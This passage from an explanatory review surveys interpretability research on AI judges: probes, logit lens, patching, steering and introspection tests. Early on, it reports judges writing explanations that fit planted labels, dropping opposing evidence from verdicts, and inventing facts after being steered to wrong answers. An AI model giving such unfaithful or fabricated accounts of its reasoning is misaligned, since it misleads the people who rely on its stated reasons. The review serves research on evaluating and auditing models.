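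Written reasoning can also contain opposing evidence that the verdict leaves out. In one of Xu's tests, the judge listed the evidence on each side of a claim before ruling on it. On claims labelled in the dataset as having conflicting evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra ruled for one side 27 times, and in 18 of those cases its list included evidence for the other side. The same was true of 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33 one-sided rulings. Ruling for one side can be reasonable if the opposing evidence is weak, and Xu did not have people confirm the labels.

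In other cases the reasoning gives a misleading account of where the verdict came from. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) planted misleading labels on summaries and found that judges often wrote explanations to fit the labels. The experiment covered only summaries and reports no confidence intervals, so the size of the effect is uncertain. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that probes could predict a model's final answer before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered the activations to push the model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes invented facts to support that answer.

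## Studies that read judgements from a model's activations

Nearly every study described so far uses the model's output as evidence, whether a word, a probability or a paragraph. With an open-weight model, researchers can also record the activations behind the output and test whether they contain a better judgement than the one it outputs. Outsiders can't do this with the strongest commercial models, so this evidence comes from open-weight models, most of them fairly small.

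### Training a probe

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each token's position it keeps a list of up to several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to that list. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into logits, which are scores for each possible next token. To study a rating, researchers usually record the list at the position just before the verdict.

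A probe predicts a label from these numbers. Suppose there were only two, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the label recorded whether people found an email polite. A typical probe computes

$$P(\text{polite}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + b)}}$$

With weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and $b = -0.3$, activations of 2 and −1 give a sum of 0.8 and a probability of 0.69. Training adjusts the weights and $b$ to fit the labels but doesn't change the language model.

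A probe with thousands of activations as inputs can usually fit the labels of a few hundred emails perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalize large weights and test the probe only on items it wasn't trained on. In five-fold cross-validation, they train on four fifths of the items, test on the rest, and repeat until every item has been in a test set. They may also repeat the procedure with shuffled labels. If the two labels are equally common, the probe should then be right about 50% of the time, and a much higher figure would suggest a flaw in the procedure.

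These checks show that the probe can predict the labels, but not how it does so. If people in the sample preferred short emails, a probe could pass every check by reading the email's length from the activations.

### A provisional answer at every layer

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own last step, which normally turns the final layer's activations into logits, to the activations of earlier layers. This gives provisional probabilities for the answers at each layer.

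In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) planted errors in news summaries and used the lens on two 32-layer models trained as judges, Themis and Prometheus, as the models rated the summaries. The probability of the ratings 1 to 5 was almost zero until about layer 22, then rose steeply. The rating settled at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus, whatever the type of error. Themis settled on 2 for summaries with a wrong name or a reversed meaning and on 4 for those with a wrong tense.

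The earlier layers may still have contained information about the errors, because the lens can detect only information that is already in the form the last step expects. A trained probe can detect information in other forms.

Ratings read from an earlier layer can match human ratings better than those read from the top layer. In *Beyond the Surface*, Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) computed expected-value scores at every layer of two models and compared them with human ratings. Agreement was highest at roughly layers 20 to 30 and dropped at the very top. They suggest that the top layer specializes in predicting the next token and loses some fine detail about quality.

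Their method, LAGER, combines the layers. If $z^{(l)}$ holds the logits of the permitted ratings at layer $l$, LAGER computes

$$z = \sum_{l=0}^{L} w_l z^{(l)}$$

and then takes the expected value in the usual way. Suppose the logit of Yes minus the logit of No is −2 at one layer, −1 at the next and +1 at the last. A forced read gives Yes. The average difference is −0.67, which gives Yes a probability of only 0.34.

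Lai and colleagues tested LAGER with equal weights and with weights tuned on a small set of human ratings. These are the average rank correlations with human ratings on three benchmarks, with and without written reasoning:

| Model | Most likely rating | Expected value | LAGER, equal weights | LAGER, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.349 | 0.352 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.386 | 0.429 | 0.482 | 0.484 |
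| InternLM3 8B | 0.417 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.501 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.474 | 0.499 | 0.509 | 0.531 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.498 | 0.530 | 0.537 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.519 | 0.495 | 0.569 | 0.570 |

The equal-weights column is more informative because that version isn't fitted to human ratings. Its advantage over the ordinary expected value in five of the six models therefore can't come from training on the answers. The advantage is tiny for two of those five, and InternLM3 did worse with equal weights than with the ordinary expected value.

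### Three latent ratings compared

Girrbach and colleagues' latent ratings are scores taken from a judge's probabilities or activations instead of the number it writes. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, they compared three: the expected value, the probability of "yes" when asked whether a response is good, and the output of a probe. They trained the probe on responses labelled good or bad according to an existing set of preferences. The table gives average accuracy at picking the better of two responses, and the average correlation with ratings of single responses:

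| Rating | Phi-4, pairs | Phi-4, single | Qwen3 14B, pairs | Qwen3 14B, single | Prometheus, pairs | Prometheus, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, 1 to 10 | 74% | 0.59 | 74% | 0.53 | 66% | 0.36 |
| Expected value | 80% | 0.59 | 64% | 0.29 | failed | failed |
| Probability of "yes" | 76% | 0.52 | 78% | 0.46 | failed | failed |
| Probe | 80% | 0.46 | 78% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.40 |

The probe was most useful where the probabilities were poor. Prometheus didn't follow prompts that asked for only a rating or a "yes", but a probe could still distinguish good responses from bad ones. For Phi-4, the expected value did as well as the probe on pairs and needed no training.

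On single responses, the probe was worse than the written rating for two of the three judges. Girrbach and colleagues think this is because training on good/bad labels pushes the probe's outputs towards the extremes. Two other things affect the comparison. The judge wrote feedback before giving its written rating, and ties between written ratings, which are common with whole numbers, counted as coin flips.

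Training a probe on responses labelled good if they came from strong models and bad if they came from weak ones worked almost as well as training it on preference data. For Phi-4, the probe scored 79% on pairs, compared with 80% using preference data. This method removes the need for preference data, but the probe might partly be detecting how strong models write.

*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found that small models' activations contain strong signals about quality even when their written judgements are poor. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) uses a judge's activations and rating logits to predict corrections that bring its ratings closer to the full distribution of human ratings. This would be useful where simulated raters agree with each other too much.

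### A benchmark where the better-looking answer is worse

When a judge picks the wrong answer, the model may lack the information needed to pick the right one, or it may contain that information without it affecting the verdict. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) investigates this question in 50 open-weight judges, using the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the better-looking answer follows the instruction less well.

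They trained two probes on the human labels. The lens probe uses the provisional verdict from each layer, so for a 40-layer model it learns 40 weights and one constant. The other uses the residual stream, compressed to 48 numbers. These are the average rates of agreement with the human labels:

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Verdict, one order | 48.3% |
| Verdict, averaged over both orders | 45.6% |
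| Always choosing the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| Lens probe | 75.8% |
| Residual-stream probe | 84.6% |
| Lens probe, surface features removed | 61.0% |
| Residual-stream probe, surface features removed | 68.6% |
| The same with shuffled labels | 50.7% |

Averaging over both orders made the verdicts slightly worse. It removed a position bias that had been partly hiding a bias towards long answers, and on this benchmark the long answer is usually wrong.

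Mukherjee and Sitaram use the term "internal-output gap" for the difference between what a judge represents internally and what its verdict shows. Taken at face value, the gap here is 39 percentage points. These judges did well on the easy part of LLMBar, where their median accuracy was 89%, and not every judge fails on the adversarial part, since GPT-4o did much better than chance on it in the JUDGE-BENCH comparison.

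The verdicts were also forced one-word answers. One of the judges, Mistral Small 24B, answered in the expected format only 0.3% of the time before fine-tuning. Some of the gap between the probe and the verdicts may therefore come from forcing the answer, and verdicts the judges wrote freely might have been closer to the probe's.

### How much of the gap is length?

Always picking the shorter answer would score 79.9%, better than the lens probe and not far below the residual-stream probe. A model's activations almost certainly contain information about the answers' lengths, so a probe trained on these labels could score well by learning to prefer short answers.

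To test this, the researchers measured nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. They subtracted the part of the activations that these features could predict and trained the probes on the remainder. The residual-stream probe's agreement fell from 84.6% to 68.6%, which is still 18 points higher than with shuffled labels. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, a probe reached 68.4% agreement, while the averaged verdict reached 48.2%. This is probably the fairest comparison, because always choosing the shorter answer no longer helps.

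So for all 50 judges, the probes picked up something besides the nine features. It could still include surface features that nobody measured, such as a confident tone.

### The advantage of seeing the labels

The comparison is also uneven because the probe learns from human labels and the judge gives its verdict without them. To see how much this mattered, Mukherjee and Sitaram gave other methods the same labels. They fine-tuned four judges on 256 labelled pairs using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. On LLMBar, the judges' original verdicts were right 43.7% of the time, the probe 77.4% and the fine-tuned judges 88.1%. A few hundred labels evidently help a great deal on this benchmark, whether the probe or the judge learns from them.

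The methods ranked differently with more labels and a larger judge. After full fine-tuning on 3,349 labels, Mistral Small 24B scored 65.9% on a mixed test set, down from its original 70.0%, while a probe trained on the same labels scored 75.3%. But the researchers used standard fine-tuning settings without trying to improve them, and most of the drop came from questions about safety.

A probe trained on one benchmark also transferred badly to others. Performance fell by 29 percentage points when a probe trained on LLMBar was applied to RewardBench 2. Pooling several datasets before training allowed some transfer, but the gain was only about 3 points. The probes seem to learn, at least in part, what counts as the better answer on a particular benchmark. Probes that recovered a general sense of quality missing from the verdicts should have transferred better.

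Probes transferred somewhat better between judges. On LLMBar, a probe trained on the activations of 49 judges scored about 8 points higher on average than the verdicts of the 50th. On JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, it scored slightly lower than the verdicts.

### Predicting when a probe will help

Mukherjee and Sitaram repeated the comparison on eight benchmarks. For each one they computed a surface-confound score, the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the lengths of the two answers. A score near 0.5 means that length reveals nothing about which answer people preferred. All the other figures are percentages of agreement with human labels:

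| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Lens probe | Residual-stream probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 75.8 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 69.0 | 81.5 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
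| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 55.5 |

The lens probe beat the one-order verdict on all eight benchmarks, by 11.7 points on average. But a researcher can get much of that gain by asking the judge twice and averaging the answers, which needs no labels and no access to activations. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, the lens probe did no better than averaging. Its mean lead over averaging is only 1.5 points when the two benchmarks with the highest scores are excluded.

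The surface-confound score predicts the lens probe's gain over the one-order verdict, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Scores from one run also predicted the gains in a second run, with a correlation of 0.95. As a rule of thumb, Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest using a probe when the score is above about 0.75. Computing the score requires some human labels, but a researcher would need those to train the probe anyway.

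The correlation is less informative about why probes help. The paper's explanation is that surface features mislead the judge's output while the activations keep better information, but a probe that read only length would have produced much the same pattern. Its accuracy would equal the surface-confound score, so its gain would be that score minus the verdict's accuracy. Calculated from the table, this hypothetical gain has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the score.

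MT-Bench gives better evidence that the probes detect more than length, though the gain there is modest. Length alone reaches 62% accuracy, the averaged verdict 69.7% and the residual-stream probe 75.6%. Some of the probe's advantage might come from combining the verdict with length, since the activations contain both. On RewardBench 2, the nine surface features alone predict the label 98% of the time, but a probe trained without them still scored 8.6 points higher than with shuffled labels.

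Mukherjee and Sitaram's explanation also implies that a probe shouldn't help when a judge scores one answer at a time, because the judge can't be misled by the length or position of a rival answer. They tested this on two datasets of 80 items each, using human rubric scores for answers in Indian languages. The probe gave no advantage, but its scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.017 and −0.053, and the judges' own scores at −0.006 and 0.013. Because neither method found any signal, the test can't show much about where the signal gets lost.

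LAGER's results suggest the opposite, since it also scores single answers and usually outperforms the last layer. Mukherjee and Sitaram reconcile the two by proposing that activations help whenever the error arises at the output stage, and that misleading surface features are only one cause of such errors. Badly calibrated probabilities, like Qwen3 14B's in the comparison of latent ratings, would be another.

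### Probes trained without human labels

The objection about labels does not apply to a probe trained without human preferences. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, built one from contrast pairs. Applied to the email task, their method would give the model the same two emails twice, followed once by "the more polite email is Choice 1" and once by "the more polite email is Choice 2", and record the activations at the last token each time.

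Most of what the two sets of activations contain is the same, because the emails are the same. Subtracting one from the other removes it. The researchers also subtract the average activations for each ending, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, to remove the general difference between the tokens "1" and "2":

$$d = (h_1 - \mu_1) - (h_2 - \mu_2)$$

They then use principal component analysis to find the direction along which $d$ varies most across all the pairs, and assume that this direction separates correct statements from incorrect ones. The procedure uses no labels, but someone still has to determine which end of the direction means "correct".

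For every model except the half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, this unsupervised probe agreed with the reference answers better than prompting did on three datasets about text quality and three about common sense. Prompting used both orders of each pair, so position bias doesn't explain the difference. A supervised probe trained on 5,000 labelled examples usually did better still and outperformed fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2.

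The unsupervised probes also worked on tasks they were not built from. With Llama 3.1 70B, an unsupervised probe built from pairs of news summaries picked the sensible ending of a short story with an F1 score of 0.99, compared with 0.87 for a supervised probe. Maiya and colleagues suggest that labels lead a supervised probe to pick up details specific to one task. This could help explain why probes trained on LLMBar's labels failed elsewhere, though the two studies used different methods and benchmarks.

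Probes can also avoid human labels by predicting the judge's own behaviour. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) trained probes to predict whether swapping two responses would change which one a judge preferred. The judge wrote brief reasoning and a confidence score before its verdict, and the probes used activations only from the run with the responses in their original order. The probes' AUC ranged from 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.85 for Qwen3-8B. A simpler predictor based on the judge's stated confidence, verdict and logits and the response lengths reached 0.51 and 0.78 for the same two judges.

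Without retraining, the probes predicted flips on MT-Bench about as well or better, with AUCs from 0.69 to 0.85. That could save researchers from judging every pair twice, although Shaik and colleagues didn't measure how much work this would save. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used directions associated with known biases to predict judges' failures on three new benchmarks. Their method did much better than methods that use only the text.

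### Information the judge may not have used

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, whether or not the model uses it. This is only one of the four meanings of "internal judgement" distinguished earlier. For example, a model's activations might separately record that an email contains "please", that it is short and that it mentions an earlier message. A probe trained on politeness ratings could learn to add these up into a decent measure of politeness, even if the model itself never does.

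Maiya and colleagues tested whether the judges used the directions their probes had found. They removed the probe's direction from the last token's activations at every layer, then had five models judge MT-Bench again. F1 changed by at most 0.03 with both supervised and unsupervised probes. They take this as evidence that the judges did not rely on those directions.

The same information could also exist along other directions, which the model could still use after the researchers removed one. Their probes read activations after the prompt has already named a choice, so the probes may detect whether a completed statement fits what the model has learned, which is not necessarily what the model uses to choose an answer.

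Mukherjee and Sitaram argue that human preferences can be decoded from the judges' activations and, from separate experiments, that changing activations can change verdicts. They don't claim that the judges used the information the probes found, and they deliberately avoid saying that a judge "knows" the right answer. Evidence that a judge uses such information is stronger when researchers start from a direction in its activations that affects its rating. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports such a direction, which recovers a supervised probe's signal without being trained on the probe's labels.

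## Experiments that alter a model's activations while it judges

Probes can't show whether the information they find affects the verdict. To find out, researchers change the activations partway through the computation.

### Patching, ablation and steering

In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream. Researchers can intervene on the attention heads, the MLPs, or the residual stream itself.

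Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher could save the activations from a polite email, paste them in at one layer while the model rates a rude email, and see whether the rating rises. Vasava and Jiang measure the effect of a patch as the share of the original difference that it restores:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}}{X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

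If the polite email scores 4.2, the rude one 2.2 and the rude one with the patch 3.7, the effect is 0.75.

Ablation removes something. A researcher might set one attention head's output to zero to see whether the model still favours whichever response came first. Steering adds something, such as a direction associated with politeness, to see whether a neutral email gets a higher rating. If $h$ is the list of activations, $u$ a direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ the strength of the push, then removing a direction and steering along it are

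$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u \qquad \text{and} \qquad h' = h + \alpha u$$

If the activations are $h = (2, -1)$ and the direction is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $h \cdot u = 0.4$. Removing the direction gives $(1.76, -1.32)$, and steering with a strength of 2 gives $(3.2, 0.6)$.

These experiments also need random changes of the same size as a control, because almost any large change can alter a network's answer.

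### One evaluator for several formats

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues used these methods to study why a model's judgement changes with the answer format. They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The five tasks were to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences are similar, whether a chatbot's reply is helpful and whether a review is positive. Each model judged the same items both with a rating from 1 to 5 and with a category, such as Yes or No.

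The paper opens with two sentences that both describe a boy jumping into a lake. Google's Gemma-3-12B rated their similarity 3 out of 5, then answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Both answers are poor, since the sentences match. But the answers don't strictly contradict each other, because a rater who calls sentences similar only when they score 4 or higher would give both.

To find which connections in the network produce a rating, the researchers paired items with opposite correct answers, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence of the same length in tokens. A connection between two components matters if the activations it carries differ between the two items and the rating is sensitive to that difference. They estimated each connection's importance by multiplying the difference by the gradient, which measures how much the expected rating changes when the receiving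 component's input changes slightly. For grammar in Gemma-3-12B, they ranked about 1.46 million connections by this estimate. They then tested the rankings by patching. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 top-ranked connections recovered nearly all of the rating difference, while restoring random connections recovered almost none.

Feldhus and colleagues traced the connections for both answer formats. They call the parts that appear in both the "Latent Evaluator" and the parts specific to one format "Task Formatters". On their account, the Latent Evaluator computes the judgement and the Task Formatters convert it into a digit or a word. If so, disagreements between formats would mostly be errors in that conversion.

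Overlap doesn't show that the shared components do the evaluating. For grammar in Gemma-3-12B, the three shared attention heads are in layers 45 to 47 and mostly pass information from the end of the instruction to the answer position. The nine heads that appear only in the rating format range from layer 6 to layer 44. The format-specific attention heads therefore mostly come before the shared ones, although some shared MLPs are in early layers.

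The map also depends on the method used to make it. In a comparison on ten pairs of items with ACDC, a slower method that tests each connection separately, only 2% to 3% of the connections found by either method were found by both. That is still well above chance, and the two methods' results overlapped more on which components matter.

### A control that destroys too much

If the shared part specializes in judging, removing it should ruin the model's ratings but leave its factual knowledge mostly intact. Feldhus and colleagues set the shared components' outputs to zero and gave the models tests of knowledge. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads and MLPs. These are the percentages correct on multiple-choice medical questions and on completing factual sentences:

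| Model | Medical: intact | Shared part removed | Random parts removed | Facts: intact | Shared part removed | Random parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78 | 48 | 20 | 44.7 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 47 | 22 | 62.7 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79 | 18 | 56 | 60.3 | 49.7 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88 | 85 | 63 | 62.3 | 54.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79 | 82 | 80 | 59.3 | 46.3 | 62.3 |

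Random removal lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the medical questions to slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, so it essentially broke both models. Doing less damage than random removal is therefore a weak test of whether the shared part is separate from the rest.

Removing the shared part also lowered these two models' accuracy on the medical questions by about 30 percentage points and eliminated nearly all of their ability to complete facts. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that factual recall in these models doesn't rely on the shared part, because removing it did not clearly do more damage than the control. But where the control already leaves accuracy close to zero, removing the shared part can hardly lower it further.

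Qwen2.5-14B is better evidence for separateness, since removing its shared part lowered its score on the medical questions by only 3 points. The random control adds little evidence, because its three trials had a standard deviation of 31 points. Gemma-3-27B did just as well on the medical questions after either removal, but it lost 13 points on factual sentences only when the researchers removed the shared part.

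The split fails most clearly in Gemma-3-12B, whose medical score fell to 18%, compared with 56% for random removal. Removing only its three shared heads lowered the score to 63%, while removing three random heads did not lower it. Restoring 200 connections also failed to recover this model's ratings of reviews or chatbot replies. The example of the boy and the lake comes from Gemma-3-12B, the model that fits the proposed explanation worst.

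The evidence about ratings comes from a different kind of ablation. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers replaced activations with those from the opposite item, and ratings collapsed after enough replacements. They had chosen connections where such a swap was expected to change the rating, so the collapse is unsurprising. A more direct test of specialization would set the same components to zero and compare the damage to judgement and to knowledge with the damage from removing random components.

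### Carrying a judgement from one format to another

Feldhus and colleagues tested the shared part more directly by moving its activations between formats. They saved the activations while a model rated an item very highly, then pasted them in while the same model answered a categorical question about an item that would normally get a negative answer. If the shared part carries a judgement that both formats use, the answer should become positive. It did in these percentages of cases:

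| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100* | 92* | 25* | 15 | 0 |
| Sentence follows | 99 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Similarity | 100 | 5 | – | 50 | 97 |
| Reviews | 66 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chatbot replies | 100 | 41 | 22* | 8* | 5* |

*26 or fewer pairs.

With the patch, Qwen2.5-7B gave the positive answer in the new format. It never answered "5", which it might have done if the patch had copied the old answer. A useful control would be to paste in activations from an item with a very low rating, which should leave the answer negative.

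In 16 of the 24 combinations, however, the transfer changed fewer than half of the answers. Feldhus and colleagues attribute these failures to the output parts. For example, they argue that a choice among three labels spreads the transferred signal too thinly for any label to dominate. They also acknowledge that the saved activations may be specific to the rating format. Their account would be easier to test if they predicted which models and tasks should fail. Without such predictions, they can count a success as evidence for the shared evaluator and always attribute a failure to the output parts.

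Transfers in the other direction rarely worked. Pasting activations from a confident Yes into a rating prompt raised the rating to 4 or 5 in fewer than 7% of cases for all but two of the combinations tested. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the expected rating for grammar fell from 2.29 to 1.65.

When Qwen2.5-7B rated whether one sentence follows from another, steering it with a direction taken from grammar ratings raised its average rating from 2.75 to 4.94. In Gemma-3-12B, such directions also raised ratings on other tasks, while random directions of the same size lowered them in all 20 runs. These directions therefore aren't specific to grammar. They might represent a favourable judgement or just make the model more likely to output a high number.

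Adding directions from Yes/No similarity questions to rating prompts lowered the average similarity rating in two models, barely changed it in two and raised it by 0.43 in one. The researchers read this failure to raise ratings consistently as further evidence for separate formatters. It also counts against a format-independent judgement, because a direction representing "similar" should have raised the rating whichever format it came from.

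### Information that the answer misreads

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides independent evidence that a model can represent something and still use that information incorrectly when it answers. Laubrock asked six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions to judge whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Post-training is the further training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers separated them poorly and often ranked them in the wrong order.

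A general preference for answering "human" shifts the evidence for all texts equally, so it can't reverse their ranking. Something else must have reversed the evidence. Post-training made the answers worse on average, lowering sensitivity (the distance between the two kinds of text) by 0.34 standard deviations.

Laubrock located the change by patching activations between versions of the same model. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage of training, patches from the middle layers onwards transferred the change in answers when they covered the tokens after the text, such as the question, but not when they covered the text itself. This suggests that, by that depth, post-training had mainly changed how the models used the information to answer the question.

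Post-training can also have the opposite effect. In every model, probes could distinguish true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers until they were post-trained. In another experiment, adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the training data improved forced judgements of who wrote newspaper and textbook texts, but reversed those for chat messages, making them a worse guide to authorship.

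These results support the idea that an output stage can fail on its own. They don't show that this stage is a separate set of components, which is what Feldhus and colleagues propose. An experiment that combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another traced the change in authorship judgements to the weights of early layers, so the change isn't confined to the end of the network.

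### How early a verdict can be changed

Mukherjee and Sitaram patched activations in 41 open-weight judges. They gave each judge the same two answers in both orders. At ten depths in the network, they replaced the residual stream at the final token of one run with that of the other and recorded the earliest depth at which most verdicts changed. The median was 58% of the way through the network, but the logit lens did not show the final verdict until 91%. The patching depth was earlier than the logit-lens depth in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements.

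After such a patch, later layers can still draw on the original prompt through the other tokens, so a changed verdict means the patched information at the final token outweighed whatever those layers added. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest that the middle layers hold this information in a form that later layers can use but the lens can't decode.

The 58% figure is the earliest depth at which a patch usually works, and the model may still form its verdict gradually over many layers. It is approximate, because each judge was tested on only 8 to 12 pairs. When judges scored single answers against a rubric, the verdict formed later, at 90% to 100% of the model's depth.

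Vasava and Jiang patched activations in two judges that rate news summaries and traced some of the steps between a planted error and the rating. In Themis, which has 32 layers, early MLPs responded to the error at the token where it occurred. Attention in layers 13 to 15 then carried information about the error to the final token. MLPs in later layers turned that information into a rating, which the lens could read at layer 26. Llama-3-8B, which Themis was built from, routed information in the same way, but its rating became readable two layers later. Training Themis as a judge therefore seems to have adjusted a mechanism that Llama-3-8B already had.

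### The pathways of position and length bias

Some of the clearest causal results concern biases. Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked attention heads by their influence on position bias and removed the top ones, which reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, while removing random heads reduced it by about 3%. Removing heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias on other benchmarks by 51%.

The researchers found a direction in the residual stream for length bias and removed it. The bias went from 0.41 to −0.11 on their measure, a slight overcorrection, but agreement with human labels did not change. Removing a judge's preference for long answers doesn't give it another basis for picking the better one.

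These pathways are easy to misidentify. Direct logit attribution, a common shortcut, calculates how much each component adds directly to the logits of the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared its ranking of components with the effects of removing them and found a correlation of 0.31. The shortcut missed most of the effect because 82% of it was indirect, produced by components changing what later components did. Studies that locate a judgement or a bias by attribution alone therefore need to be checked by intervention.

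### Steering scores down and back up

Xu and colleagues steered scoring biases in both directions. They added cues that left an answer's substance unchanged, such as a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful. Unfavourable notes like this lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Favourable notes also lowered them, by about half a point, so the scores didn't simply track the reviewers' reported opinion.

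People who compared answers with and without such cues rated them almost exactly equal in quality. This supports calling the effect a bias, but people had the advantage of seeing that the two answers were otherwise the same, while the judge scored one answer at a time.

The researchers then took cases in which a cue had lowered the score by at least 2 points and calculated the difference between the activations with and without the cue. Adding this direction to the activations for an answer without the cue lowered its score, and subtracting it from the activations for an answer with the cue brought the score close to what it was without the cue. They set the strength so that at least 93% of outputs were still valid scores. Random directions of the same size had at most a tenth of the effect.

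Directions taken from other biases served as a control, because a direction can lower scores without representing the cue. The matching direction had 2 to 2.5 times as much effect as these, and they had 2.8 to 4.5 times as much effect as a random direction. Each direction therefore seems to contain a part specific to its bias and a more general part, which could simply push scores down.

The general push is a particular concern for the reviewer note, because the researchers steered that bias at layer 31 of a 32-layer model. Hardly any computation remains after that layer, so the vector may mostly be raising the logits of low numbers. Steering for another bias, about whether someone had revised the answer, worked at layer 7, which leaves much more computation to follow.

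Xu and colleagues claim only that these directions are sufficient to change scores. The original bias might affect scores through another mechanism, and subtracting the direction might only offset the bias's effect, as adding 1.56 points to every affected score would.

### From a cause of the verdict to a judgement

These interventions show that some internal states cause verdicts, but such a state might represent only one factor in the judgement, such as the email's length. Steering along a direction that cleanly separates polite emails from rude ones could also have an unexpected effect, since Laubrock cites work in which steering along a direction that distinguishes a concept promoted the opposite behaviour.

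If a model had an internal state that amounted to a judgement, changing that state should move its answers in the expected direction in every format. Feldhus and colleagues come closest to testing this, and their transfers between ratings and categories mostly failed outside one model. There is also no sign that probes recover human preferences from the same state that sets the verdict. Across Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges, the depth at which a patch first changed the verdict was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how much a probe improved on the verdict.

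Nearly all of these experiments trace the computation behind a single forced answer. If the judge reasoned at length first, researchers would also have to trace the computation through all of that reasoning.

Like the probe studies, these experiments used open-weight models, and the results may not carry over to the strongest commercial ones. Even within the Qwen2.5 family, the transfer from ratings to categories was less successful in the 14-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one on all five tasks. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, success fell from 99% to 4%.

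## What models say about their own judgements

When a model answers Yes to the question about the office email, the researcher can ask a follow-up, such as "How polite did you find it, from 0 to 9?" or "How sure are you?" The model will usually give a number, but that number is another one-word judgement, with its own prompt and readout. The earlier Yes is also now part of the text the model is continuing, so the model could give a sensible answer such as 7 just because a high number fits a Yes.

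*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for counting a self-report as introspection. The report must be accurate. It must also depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. This influence must run inside the network, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent something about the state, such as that it is unusual, rather than merely put the state into words. A rating of 7 given after a visible "Yes" may be accurate but still fail the third condition, because the model may have based the rating on the written "Yes".

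### Planting a thought and asking about it

Nobody knows in advance what a model's internal judgement of an email is, so there is nothing to check its report against. Lindsey avoided this problem by putting the model into a known state. For a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

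With the injection at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, detected it and named the concept about 20% of the time. The model reported the injection before it had written the word for the concept, so it can't have inferred the injection from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never reported an injected thought. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

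That last control is essential for one-word reports, as Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found with Llama 3.1 8B in *Detecting the Disturbance*. They forced the model to answer YES or NO when asked whether it had detected an injected thought. After they subtracted its usual preference for NO, the model seemed to detect the strongest early injections with 97.3% accuracy. But the same injections also pushed it towards YES on control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The logit of YES minus the logit of NO rose by 3.19 for the question about injections and by 3.22 for the control questions, so a general shift towards YES explains the apparent detection without introspection.

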